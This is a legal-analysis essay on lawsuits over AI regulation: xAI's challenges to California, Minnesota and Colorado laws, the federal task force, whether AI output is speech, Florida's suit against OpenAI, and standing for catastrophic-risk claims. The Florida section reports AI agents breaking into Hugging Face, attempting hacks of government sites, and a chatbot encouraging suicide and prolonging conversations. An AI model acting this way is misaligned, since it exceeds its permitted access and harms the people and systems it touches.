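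Amazon lost its main case in November 2025, 28 months after filing. The German fashion retailer Zalando had lost a similar case in September, after arguing that the Commission had overcounted its users and that the rules were too uncertain. The court accepted the Commission's figure of about 83 million users, well above the 45 million threshold, because Zalando could not separate the customers who saw outside sellers' products from those who did not. Even a company that wins may get no immediate relief. Meta and TikTok persuaded the court in September 2025 to annul the Commission's decisions on their supervisory fees, but the court kept the decisions in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the legal basis.

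Developers have little room to bring an American-style challenge to the EU's AI Act. The deadline for a direct court challenge to the Act passed in early October 2024, and a private company would also have had to show that the Act affected it directly and individually, a test few companies can meet for general legislation. A developer can still argue that a rule is unlawful when it contests a later decision against it, such as a fine, or in a national court, which may refer the question to the Court of Justice. Companies that wanted more time have mostly lobbied for it, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

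## Lawsuits against state AI laws in California, Minnesota and Colorado

Most of NetChoice's cases concern social media. Pre-enforcement challenges to laws written for AI are newer. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and the Grok Imagine image generator, has brought three of them in its own name. It sued California in December 2025, Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July 2026. Trial judges in California and Minnesota refused to block the laws, while Colorado agreed to a pause.

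| | California, AB 2013 | Minnesota, HF 1606 | Colorado, SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Summaries of training data | AI "nudification" of real people | Discrimination by AI decision tools |
| Signed | September 28, 2024 | May 2026 | May 17, 2024 |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | August 1, 2026 | June 30, 2026, after a postponement |
| xAI sued | December 29, 2025 | July 27, 2026 | April 9, 2026 |
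| First result | Judge denied an injunction, March 4, 2026 | Judge denied an injunction, September 4, 2026 | State agreed to a pause, April 27, 2026 |
| Latest position | In force; appeal argued November 18 | On hold during the appeal | Repealed; the pause extends to its replacement |

No judge in these cases has written that xAI will probably win, but among the three states, only California's attorney general can currently enforce the challenged law against the company.

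### California: summaries of training data

AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The requirement applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. The statute sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair-competition law, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

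xAI's first claim is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Much depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI has a respectable argument on that point, since the law covers models that companies released before it existed. But xAI must also show that a high-level summary would give away a secret, and Judge Jesus Bernal found that it had not. He accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but faulted the company's "generalized, abstract pleading," as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, recount.

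xAI could try to repair this by describing particular secrets to the judge under seal. It would still have to explain why its rivals managed without a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted summaries by January 2026, and Sokhansanj describes them as general, OpenAI's especially. If California accepts such summaries, xAI would have to show that its own would reveal more. The usual remedy for a taking is also compensation, which makes this an awkward basis for an injunction.

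The second claim is that California is compelling xAI to speak. The parties dispute how closely a judge should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny. California relies on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets a state require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information unless the duty is unjustified or too burdensome. Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny, a test between the two that courts apply to most commercial speech.

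Bernal classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare AI products, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that the state's real aim was to influence the political slant of Grok's answers. Bernal replied that the language xAI cited about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill and is not in the statute.

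The judge was less sure that the law would survive a full trial. Evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers, or that the state demands more than it needs. xAI had therefore shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing," but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. The remark may still help xAI on appeal, because the Ninth Circuit sometimes allows an injunction on "serious questions" about the merits if the hardships tip sharply toward the challenger.

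The third claim, vagueness, failed mainly because xAI identified little real uncertainty about what the law required of it. The phrase "high-level summary" is loose, but the statute lists what the summary must contain, and Bernal noted that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. The company also asked whether it would have to report on systems it licensed from others, but didn't allege that it had any. Bernal declined to answer hypothetical questions and treated the case as an as-applied challenge, although xAI's motion had described its vagueness claim as facial. An as-applied challenge avoids the comparison of lawful and unlawful applications that *Moody* requires for facial challenges, but it limits the company to problems it actually faces.

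xAI appealed, and the trial court paused its own proceedings in the meantime. The pause spares both sides the cost of discovery, but it also means that nobody is gathering the evidence Bernal thought might change the outcome. The company told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial list of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. California answered that xAI had yet to identify a specific secret. At the argument on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

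Forrest's question matters because the statute's list of topics is open-ended and the Ninth Circuit has already limited similar laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It treated those reports as opinions on contested subjects, a description that doesn't fit a dataset's size or date well. Nine days before the xAI argument, the court ruled on California's climate disclosure rules. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the state may make companies disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now may not require reports on indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. The judges could likewise allow the state to require disclosure on some of AB 2013's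 twelve topics but not others.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organization's brief supporting California. The brief argues for a relaxed standard when a law gives the public accurate information about a product, reasoning that a few large companies control what anyone can learn about their systems. A free-speech group might be expected to oppose compelled speech, so its support is some evidence that a strong view of the First Amendment does not require xAI's position.

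The suit has so far not delayed the duty, which has applied since January 1. xAI has published a summary that names broad groups of data, such as public internet material and third-party data. Delay is therefore less plausible as the sole motive here than in some of NetChoice's cases, although xAI may still hope to publish less in future.

### What the California case could mean for safety laws

A ruling for xAI could affect laws well beyond those on training data. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their models, and New York's RAISE Act also requires disclosures. Sokhansanj points out that xAI is asking courts to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or at most to speech that proposes a sale. Either limit would cast doubt on both safety laws, along with long-standing disclosure rules in finance,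 health and environmental protection. He thinks xAI is making its speech arguments mostly for appeals courts, because the law is unsettled.

SB 53 is better protected than AB 2013 against a takings claim, because developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish and the state must leave them out of its public reports. But the speech claim against SB 53 may be stronger, because a developer's account of which risks are catastrophic and what response would be adequate involves judgment, unlike a statement of when data collection began. A challenger would probably compare that account to the reports on hate speech in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The state could reply that it asks companies to describe procedures that they largely choose themselves.

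### Minnesota: a late request

Minnesota's HF 1606, the first law of its kind in the country, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. The state Senate passed it unanimously and all but one House member supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Civil penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

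xAI called the law an overbroad ban on speech based on its content. Some of its critics partly agree. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) describes dislike of both Musk and "nudify" apps as reasonable but argues that the law was not narrowly tailored. A rule about what a tool allows can catch harmless uses along with abusive ones, for example an image that an adult makes of herself.

The trial judge, Donovan Frank, did not address that argument. Governor Tim Walz had signed the law in May. xAI filed its complaint on July 27 and asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law would take effect. Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31, reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would have gone to court sooner. On September 4 he also refused a preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he relied mainly on the delay, found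 no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities heavily favored the state.

Judges in speech cases normally begin with the merits, but Frank began with the delay and so avoided deciding a difficult constitutional question on a short schedule. The timing in California was worse. xAI waited fifteen months after the governor signed AB 2013 and also sued three days before the start date, yet Bernal decided its motion on the merits. A company that waits to sue therefore risks getting a judge who will hold the delay against it. A large company with lawyers who follow state legislation has no need to take that risk.

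On October 2, four weeks after Frank's ruling, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota had been able to enforce the law for 62 days. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so nobody can cite it as a ruling that a nudification ban violates the First Amendment. The judges may have rejected Frank's view of the delay, thought the law probably unconstitutional, or only wanted to pause enforcement until they could study the case.

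xAI's own account of its product complicates the appeal. The company told the court that Grok Imagine already has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, and it has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading them. If those protections work, the state can ask what lawful speech the ban is stopping. Minnesota has also moved to dismiss the case for lack of standing. xAI can answer that no filter is perfect and that it could owe up to $500,000 when one fails. That is a credible fear, but it is a fear about liability for failed filters more than about images that xAI wants its customers to make.

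### Colorado: a pause by agreement

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the broadest state law on how businesses use AI. It covered tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or a home, and it required developers and the businesses using their tools to take steps against discrimination. It did not treat AI uses meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as violations. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

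xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law would force developers to build the state's views on diversity into their products. On April 24 the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) alleged a violation of the Equal Protection Clause, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment. Its theory has two parts. A company that must prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between racial groups will have to take race into account, and the exception for diversity permits some discrimination while the law forbids the rest.

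The first part is ambitious. Federal employment law has restricted practices with unequal effects since the 1970s. Justice Scalia suggested in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that such rules might conflict with equal protection, but the Supreme Court has never held that they do. The objection to the diversity exception was narrower, and legislators could have resolved it by deleting a sentence or two.

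The court never considered either argument. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked it to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law. In their motion, which StateScoop quotes, Weiser said he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the law until the rulemaking was complete. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on April 27. His order refers to an earlier version of the motion from xAI and Weiser alone, which suggests that Colorado was willing to pause the case before the federal government joined it.

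Weiser had little reason to refuse the agreement. Defending the 2024 law would have taken months of lawyers' time, and the legislature might have repealed it before a ruling. But the agreement gave xAI the practical benefit of a preliminary injunction without any finding on the merits.

### How the pause reaches the new law

Colorado replaced SB 24-205 on May 14 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new law narrower and notes that the state never implemented the old one. The pause on enforcement survived because the parties had worded it to cover replacement laws. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, barred enforcement of SB 24-205 "or any legislation replacing or amending" it that the legislature enacted in the same session.

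Under the order, xAI must file a motion for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The state may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on that motion. If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, 2026, the motion would be due by January 12, 2027. If the judge then took 37 days to rule, as Frank did in Minnesota, the ruling would come on February 18 and the protection would cover violations through March 4, about nine weeks after the new law takes effect.

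Those nine weeks would help a company more than nine weeks under an ordinary injunction, after which a state might still be able to punish violations committed while the injunction was in force. Colorado has given up that option, because the order bars it from punishing violations that occur during the nine weeks, even after they end. The protection applies even if xAI loses the motion, and it lasts longer the longer the judge takes to rule.

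Lawyers disagree about who benefits from the order. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, while Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes a pause of the whole law. The order's text better supports the broader reading, because it names no beneficiary and refers to violations in general. Still, a company outside the case would take a risk by relying on an agreement it did not sign and might not be able to enforce.

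The rules were still in draft in late October. Weiser's department published an interim version on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for either a grace period or at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that such a statement is not binding. Business groups would need a binding delay less if they were confident that Chung's order already protected everyone. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

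The same rulemaking covers HB 26-1263, a separate Colorado law on chatbots. That law neither replaces nor amends SB 24-205, so the pause probably does not extend to it.

### Whether the lawsuit caused the repeal

Colorado repealed its law five weeks after xAI sued, but an earlier push for a lighter law explains the repeal better than the lawsuit does. Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry had wanted changes since he signed the law in 2024. His working group published a replacement draft on March 17, 2026, 23 days before the suit. According to Bloomberg Government, that draft replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with transparency notices, and the governor's office said it had wide support from industry and consumer advocates.

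The suit may deserve some credit for the reform. In late April the National Law Review observed that political divisions had blocked reform through two earlier legislative cycles and a special session, and that nobody had yet introduced a bill. The legislature was due to adjourn on May 13. Supporters of the old law may have become more willing to compromise once they risked losing all of it in a court fight against both xAI and the federal government.

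But a late bill was normal. Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 law, called waiting until the end of the session "par for the course" and predicted a rewrite before June 30. The June start date put pressure on legislators whether or not anyone sued, and the court-approved pause reduced that pressure. The suit probably made little difference to whether Colorado repealed the law. Its clearest effect was to turn Weiser's stated intention to delay enforcement into a court order and to extend the delay to a law not yet enacted.

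xAI will now have to aim at a different statute. If the final version follows the March draft in relying on notices, the company's strongest argument will probably be compelled speech, much as in California. The Ninth Circuit's decision would not bind a Colorado judge, who sits under the Tenth Circuit, but both sides would cite it. The Justice Department may find that its equal-protection claim has lost much of its target.

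### The executive order and the AI Litigation Task Force

The federal intervention in Colorado followed from an executive order President Donald Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, for example on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws the administration considers too onerous, and sought to tie some federal broadband money to states' AI rules. The order singled out Colorado's law as one that might force AI models to "produce false results," a phrase the Justice Department repeated when it joined xAI's case.

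In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot preempt state law on its own. Without a new statute, the administration has to base its challenges to state laws on the Constitution and on federal laws written for other purposes.

The Colorado case was the administration's first litigation against a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government, and it came more than four months after the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

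Joining a private suit gives the federal government legal advantages over starting its own. To sue alone, the United States needs an injury to its own interests and a legal basis for the claim. It has both when a state law obstructs a federal statute, as in *Arizona v. United States* (2012), where federal immigration law displaced most of the contested parts of an Arizona law. No comparable statute governs AI. The right to free speech belongs to companies and individuals, and the government cannot simply assert it for them. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the attorney general could not sue a city over violations of its residents' constitutional rights without authority from Congress.

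A private plaintiff solves much of this problem. xAI has to comply with the law or risk penalties, so it can show an injury and assert its own rights. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general intervene in certain equal-protection cases if he certifies that they are of general public importance. An intervenor that asks for the same relief as the plaintiff does not have to prove standing separately. The government can also file a brief supporting a company without becoming a party or having a claim of its own.

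The Task Force could most plausibly sue alone under the Commerce Clause, since the federal government has its own interest in open trade between states. But the pork case makes such a suit hard to win, because most state AI laws treat local and outside developers alike. The Task Force therefore depends heavily on companies willing to sue. If a company settles or drops its case, the government must prove that its own claims can stand alone.

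### Is a model's output protected speech?

In California, the speech at issue is xAI's own description of its data. The Minnesota and Colorado laws raise a harder question because they govern what an AI system produces. If courts treat that output as fully protected speech, they will usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate it because of its content. A state could regulate the output much as it regulates cars or medicines if courts instead treat it as product behavior.

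Developers can base a First Amendment argument on how courts treat software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but let the government regulate what it does when a computer runs it. The argument for protecting a trained model is weaker than for source code, because a model consists largely of billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and nobody can read.

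The argument that the First Amendment protects AI output is stronger. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), accept that a program has no rights of its own. They rely instead on the rights of the company, which decides through training what kinds of answers its system will give, and of users, who want to read the answers or use the system to express themselves. The Supreme Court protected readers even where the author had no claim to protection in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a restriction on receiving foreign communist propaganda by mail.

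Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer does not express a message through a system designed to produce almost any output. The company does not know what a particular answer will be, and often could not have predicted it. Justice Barrett similarly questioned in her *Moody* concurrence whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves moderation to an AI model. This objection is weaker when a company trains a model to favor certain values, and weaker still when applied to a user who requests a particular image or text and publishes it.

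The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its chatbots for months, died by suicide. The company moved to dismiss on First Amendment grounds, comparing its product to films and video games. Judge Anne Conway allowed it to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

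States and plaintiffs often cite *Garcia*, but it gives them only limited support. Conway left the question open for a later stage and never returned to it, because the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Her decision binds no other court. It also came in a suit where a family sought damages over a death and argued that a product was defective. A developer is in a more sympathetic position when it challenges a statute that prohibits specific content before the statute is enforced.

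A law that restricts protected speech can still be upheld. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, because the ban was narrow and the harm severe. That law punished the person who spread the image, while HF 1606 regulates the maker of a tool, so the state will have to explain why it needed to regulate toolmakers. The state's chances may depend more on that explanation than on whether Grok's pictures count as speech.

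### Montana: a successful challenge to a deepfake law

In September 2026 a federal judge found that a challenge to Montana's 2025 law on election deepfakes was likely to succeed. Accountability in State Government, an independent political committee, had sent out flyers with photos of candidates, altered with AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the law, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee that he was investigating.

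The committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, sued on May 6, a week after one of the commissioner's letters. The commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge held that this did not end the dispute. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she ruled that the law restricts speech based on both content and viewpoint. She found that protecting elections was a compelling interest but that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. The other requirements for a preliminary injunction followed from the speech claim, as they usually do.

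This claim was easier than xAI's. The plaintiffs were people with a message about candidates, which is the kind of speech courts protect most strongly, and they had used AI only as a tool, so the court did not have to decide whether a model can speak. They also had letters from an investigator, while xAI had only the text of a statute. The investigation may also explain why their own delay did not hurt their case. They waited ten weeks after suing to ask for an injunction, and asked for a ruling by September 25, ahead of the November election.

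The judge granted the injunction on September 16. Citing *CASA*, she limited it to the committee and Bartel, so that fall Montana could still enforce the law against anyone else who published altered images of candidates.

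## Suing to slow or stop AI deployment

States, neighbors and advocacy groups also sue to stop companies from releasing AI products, training models or running data centers. They usually have a harder task than companies challenging state laws, because they are asking a judge to interrupt an operating business and often have to rely on laws that predate AI.

### Choosing a plaintiff and a claim

A state attorney general is usually the strongest plaintiff. Consumer protection statutes authorize attorneys general to sue on the public's behalf, so they need not show a personal injury. They can also demand documents before deciding whether to sue. For example, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for information about an incident that July in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

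Private plaintiffs in federal court need standing, but state courts set their own rules. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an advocacy group can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to. A data center's neighbors can show standing more easily, since they can point to noise, exhaust or lower home values.

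The choice of claim determines what the plaintiff has to prove and what the court can order.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Main difficulty against an AI company | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Connecting those practices to model development | Changes to the practices, refunds, and penalties in a state's suit |
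| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares | Many courts will not apply it to lawful products | Removal of the cause, or payment for it |
| Product liability | A defect or missing warning that injured someone | Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether its user caused the harm | Mostly damages after an injury |
| Environmental or planning law | A missing permit, study or public notice | It covers buildings and power plants, but not models | Cancellation of the approval, or a halt until a permit exists |

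Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product under liability law. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product claims over a chatbot app's design to go forward. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Public nuisance claims are just as uncertain. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product.

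### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and collected children's data.

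PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking damages, an injunction, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's office estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

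Florida sued OpenAI in state court and tried to keep the case there by disclaiming any federal claim and citing federal statutes only as evidence of public policy. OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

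The case returned to state court in September. The federal court found that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on violations of a federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). OpenAI's position was weaker than Florida's but had some basis, because federal courts hear a few state claims that depend on an important federal question. By then, more than three months had passed since Florida filed, and the state had not yet asked for an injunction.

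Florida asked a court on September 28 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT. The state's narrower requests, listed in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), would require OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Florida also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language.

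Florida's main legal basis is the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which lets the attorney general seek injunctions. For evidence, the state relies heavily on incidents that occurred or became public after it first sued, including the Hugging Face intrusion, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) says most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

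OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves. He said OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." On November 18, 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) listed no ruling on the request.

The narrower requests have the best chance. They match what the statute prohibits, and Florida courts generally presume irreparable harm when the state seeks an injunction that a statute authorizes. The ban on minors is harder to defend because minors have free-speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

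Florida's request to halt development is the least likely to succeed. Courts normally remedy deceptive marketing by ordering a company to stop deceiving people, and OpenAI could comply by changing its advertising. The public nuisance claim fits the request better, since a judge can order a defendant to remove the source of a nuisance. But OpenAI develops its models mainly in California, and in June Florida had asked only for an end to harmful practices within its own borders. An injunction must also specify exactly what the company may not do. A judge would have to decide who counts as independent and which guardrails are enough, and no Florida statute defines either standard.

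Florida's most original argument is that OpenAI has already agreed that it should be restrained. Shortly before the motion, the company announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Florida wrote. The pause makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that an order would cause it serious hardship. It also lets the company argue that an order is not urgent, although courts are wary of a voluntary halt that a defendant can end at any time.

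Uthmeier probably wants most of what he has asked for. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that in June he said OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook" and add parental controls. A long delay gets Florida neither. He is also an elected official who announced the motion in a video, and he has been running a criminal investigation of OpenAI since April. So the suit gives him publicity and puts pressure on the company even if the judge refuses the broadest request.

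### Why a future catastrophe is hard to bring to court

Florida alleges that ChatGPT has already harmed people who used it, but a plaintiff who fears that a future model will escape human control or help someone build a bioweapon has no injury to show yet.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI-safety advocate in Hawaii, brought such a case without outside counsel in May 2025, asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company demonstrated comprehensive safety measures. He had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety, as he recounts in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), for lack of standing.

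Otake first considered whether the alleged harm was imminent. A plaintiff seeking an injunction against future harm must show that the harm is "certainly impending," but Hunt had alleged only that AI "could" disrupt jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. A California federal judge applied the same reasoning in July 2026 to a privacy suit over Google's Gemini assistant. According to Inside Class Actions, that ruling requires plaintiffs to allege what an AI tool actually did, since its capabilities alone are not an injury.

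Hunt also had no injury of his own. He faced the same risks as every other resident, and Otake held that his expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake. She cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which another judge accepted that AI may raise grave concerns but told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting." Hunt argued that Hawaii's state courts accept expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds for standing. That argument might have helped him there, but he had sued in federal court.

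Finally, Otake doubted that an injunction would help, because other companies with comparable systems would remain if OpenAI left Hawaii. Causation is a similar problem, since a catastrophe might depend on a criminal who misuses a model or on a system that another company has yet to build. Otake allowed Hunt to try again, and in October 2025 Hunt filed an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction. OpenAI replied that his fears were still not an injury and that an order against one company would not remedy them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

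Courts applied these rules to predicted catastrophes before AI. In 2008 two men sued in a Hawaii court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear did not give them standing. Governments can also fail this test. In 2025 the United States sued in the same Hawaii court to stop the state from suing oil companies over climate change. A judge dismissed the case in April 2026 because the government's prediction of how a future lawsuit might injure it was not a concrete injury, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026). The predicted lawsuit was imminent, since Hawaii sued the oil companies one day after the federal government filed, but the harm that was supposed to follow from it was not.

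Plaintiffs have good arguments that a risk of harm is enough to let them sue. The Supreme Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as sufficient, and a risk can be substantial because the harm would be severe as well as because it is likely. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a wildfire case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reasoned that a plaintiff needs to show a smaller increase in probability when the injury would be more drastic. Ten years later, the same court let an environmental group sue over a pollutant that gave each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about one in 200,000, because a few of the group's nearly half a million members would probably develop the disease.

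Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. If a judge accepted even a thousandth of that figure as a person's risk of death, it would be 50 times the risk in the pollution case. But his figure is weaker evidence than the environmental group's quantitative estimate, which was based on known effects of radiation on skin. His is an informed opinion about events without precedent, and it covers outcomes other than death. Since the pollution case, judges have been cautious with claims based on probability, even when the statistics were good.

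The objection that everybody faces the same risk is weaker. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) that people can sue over a concrete injury even if many others share it. Otherwise, the most widespread threats would be the hardest to challenge in court. An engineered pandemic would put everyone at risk, but each person's death would still be a concrete injury.

Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) on the question of whether an injunction would help. In that case, the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases even though regulation would only slightly reduce global warming. Otake answered that Congress had expressly authorized that kind of suit. Her distinction is fair, and it suggests that a legislature could help plaintiffs by giving people a right to sue when a developer skips a required safety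 test. A plaintiff would then have a much easier time than under general tort law. Congress cannot remove the need for a real injury, but it can require less proof that a court order will help and that the harm will come soon.

Courts have also traditionally used nuisance law to prevent harm. OpenAI argued that nuisance does not apply to "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Yet in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a licensed hazardous-waste site and remove the waste before any disaster had occurred. One justice added that a court should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is severe. But the court had expert evidence about specific chemicals under the village. A plaintiff suing over AI would need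 similarly specific evidence, such as test results showing what a given model can do and how its safeguards fail.

### The nonprofits' attempt to halt five companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company). They want a California judge to halt the development and deployment of new models until the companies address potentially catastrophic risks, according to Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

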